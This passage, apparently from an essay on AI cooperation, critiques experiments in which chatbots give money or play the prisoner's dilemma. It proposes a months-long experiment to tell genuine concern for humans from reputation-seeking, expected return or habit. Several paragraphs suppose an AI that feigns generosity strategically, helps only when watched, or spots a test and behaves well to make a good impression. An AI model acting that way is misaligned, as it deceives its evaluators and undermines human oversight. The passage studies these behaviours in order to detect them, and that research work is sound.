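Another problem is that a model loses nothing it could have used later when it gives away $40 in a prompt. The conversation ends, and the model has no savings, rent or unfinished project. Even when a human recipient gets real money, the researchers usually provide it. Such experiments can show how a model behaves when it has nothing to lose, but a selfish AI might be generous then too.

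Training also affects the answers. Companies train chatbots to be helpful and agreeable, and the text they learn from includes decades of writing about the prisoner's dilemma, much of it favourable to tit-for-tat. A model may recognise the game and give the answer it learned to associate with the game. That answer doesn't show what the model would do with a year's supply of computing time it needed for a goal of its own.

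An AI with lasting goals might have a reason to look generous, like the selfish player in Kreps and colleagues' model. A short experiment wouldn't show that its generosity was strategic.

The experiments are still useful for studying today's models because they show that some cooperate readily by default. The hope that AIs would keep helping humans starts from this habit. The experiments don't show whether the models would still cooperate after further training and when doing so meant giving up something of real value.

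### How to tell concern from expected return

A better experiment would give each AI agent something to lose. Researchers could assign it a project lasting several months, such as improving a large piece of software, and a budget of computing time that it could save from week to week. Partners with their own projects would sometimes ask for part of that time, and giving it away would slow the agent's work.

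Some partners would be able to repay the agent with computing time. Others, chosen at random, would permanently lose that ability through no fault of their own, and the agent would know this. Researchers would also vary whether the partner was a human or an AI, and whether other agents could see what happened. Different motives would then lead to different behaviour.

| The agent's motive | Human who can repay | Human who can't repay, others watching | Human who can't repay, nobody watching | AI that can't repay, nobody watching |
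|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct return | Helps | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
| Reputation for helping | Helps | Helps | Refuses | Refuses |
| General habit of helping | Helps | Helps | Helps | Helps |
| Concern for humans in particular | Helps | Helps | Helps | Helps less or refuses |

Real agents would probably have mixed motives, so it would matter how much less often they helped humans who couldn't repay them. Suppose an agent helped 80% of the humans who could repay it. If, when nobody was watching, it also helped 75% of those who couldn't, expected returns would explain little of its behaviour, but they would explain most of it if that figure were only 10%.

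The experiment should also include humans who can repay but choose not to. An agent that treated them the same as humans who can't repay would be responding only to what it received, like GPT-4 in the prisoner's dilemma. To distinguish concern from habit, researchers could sometimes let the agent discover that its help wasn't reaching the person. An agent that cared would look for another way to help, while one acting out of habit might carry on as before.

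Testing more models would be better than running one model thousands of times. In Żatuchin's calculations for a study like Laurito's, testing five models with 200 trials in each condition gives a 66% chance of detecting a preference of five percentage points. Increasing the trials to 1,000 in each condition raises that chance to 81%, while testing eight models with 200 trials raises it to 86%.

Researchers could then retrain the helpful agents, rewarding them only for progress on their own projects, and measure how quickly they stop helping. If the agents stopped within a few hours, their habit of helping would offer humans little protection once companies no longer had a reason to preserve it. Helping that lasted through months of retraining would suggest a much more durable habit.

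The hardest part would be preventing agents from recognising the test. An agent that suspected researchers were watching could help everyone for a few months to make a good impression. Researchers could reduce this problem by hiding the requests among ordinary work and making help use 20% of the agent's budget instead of 1%, but a patient enough agent might still decide that the good impression was worth it.
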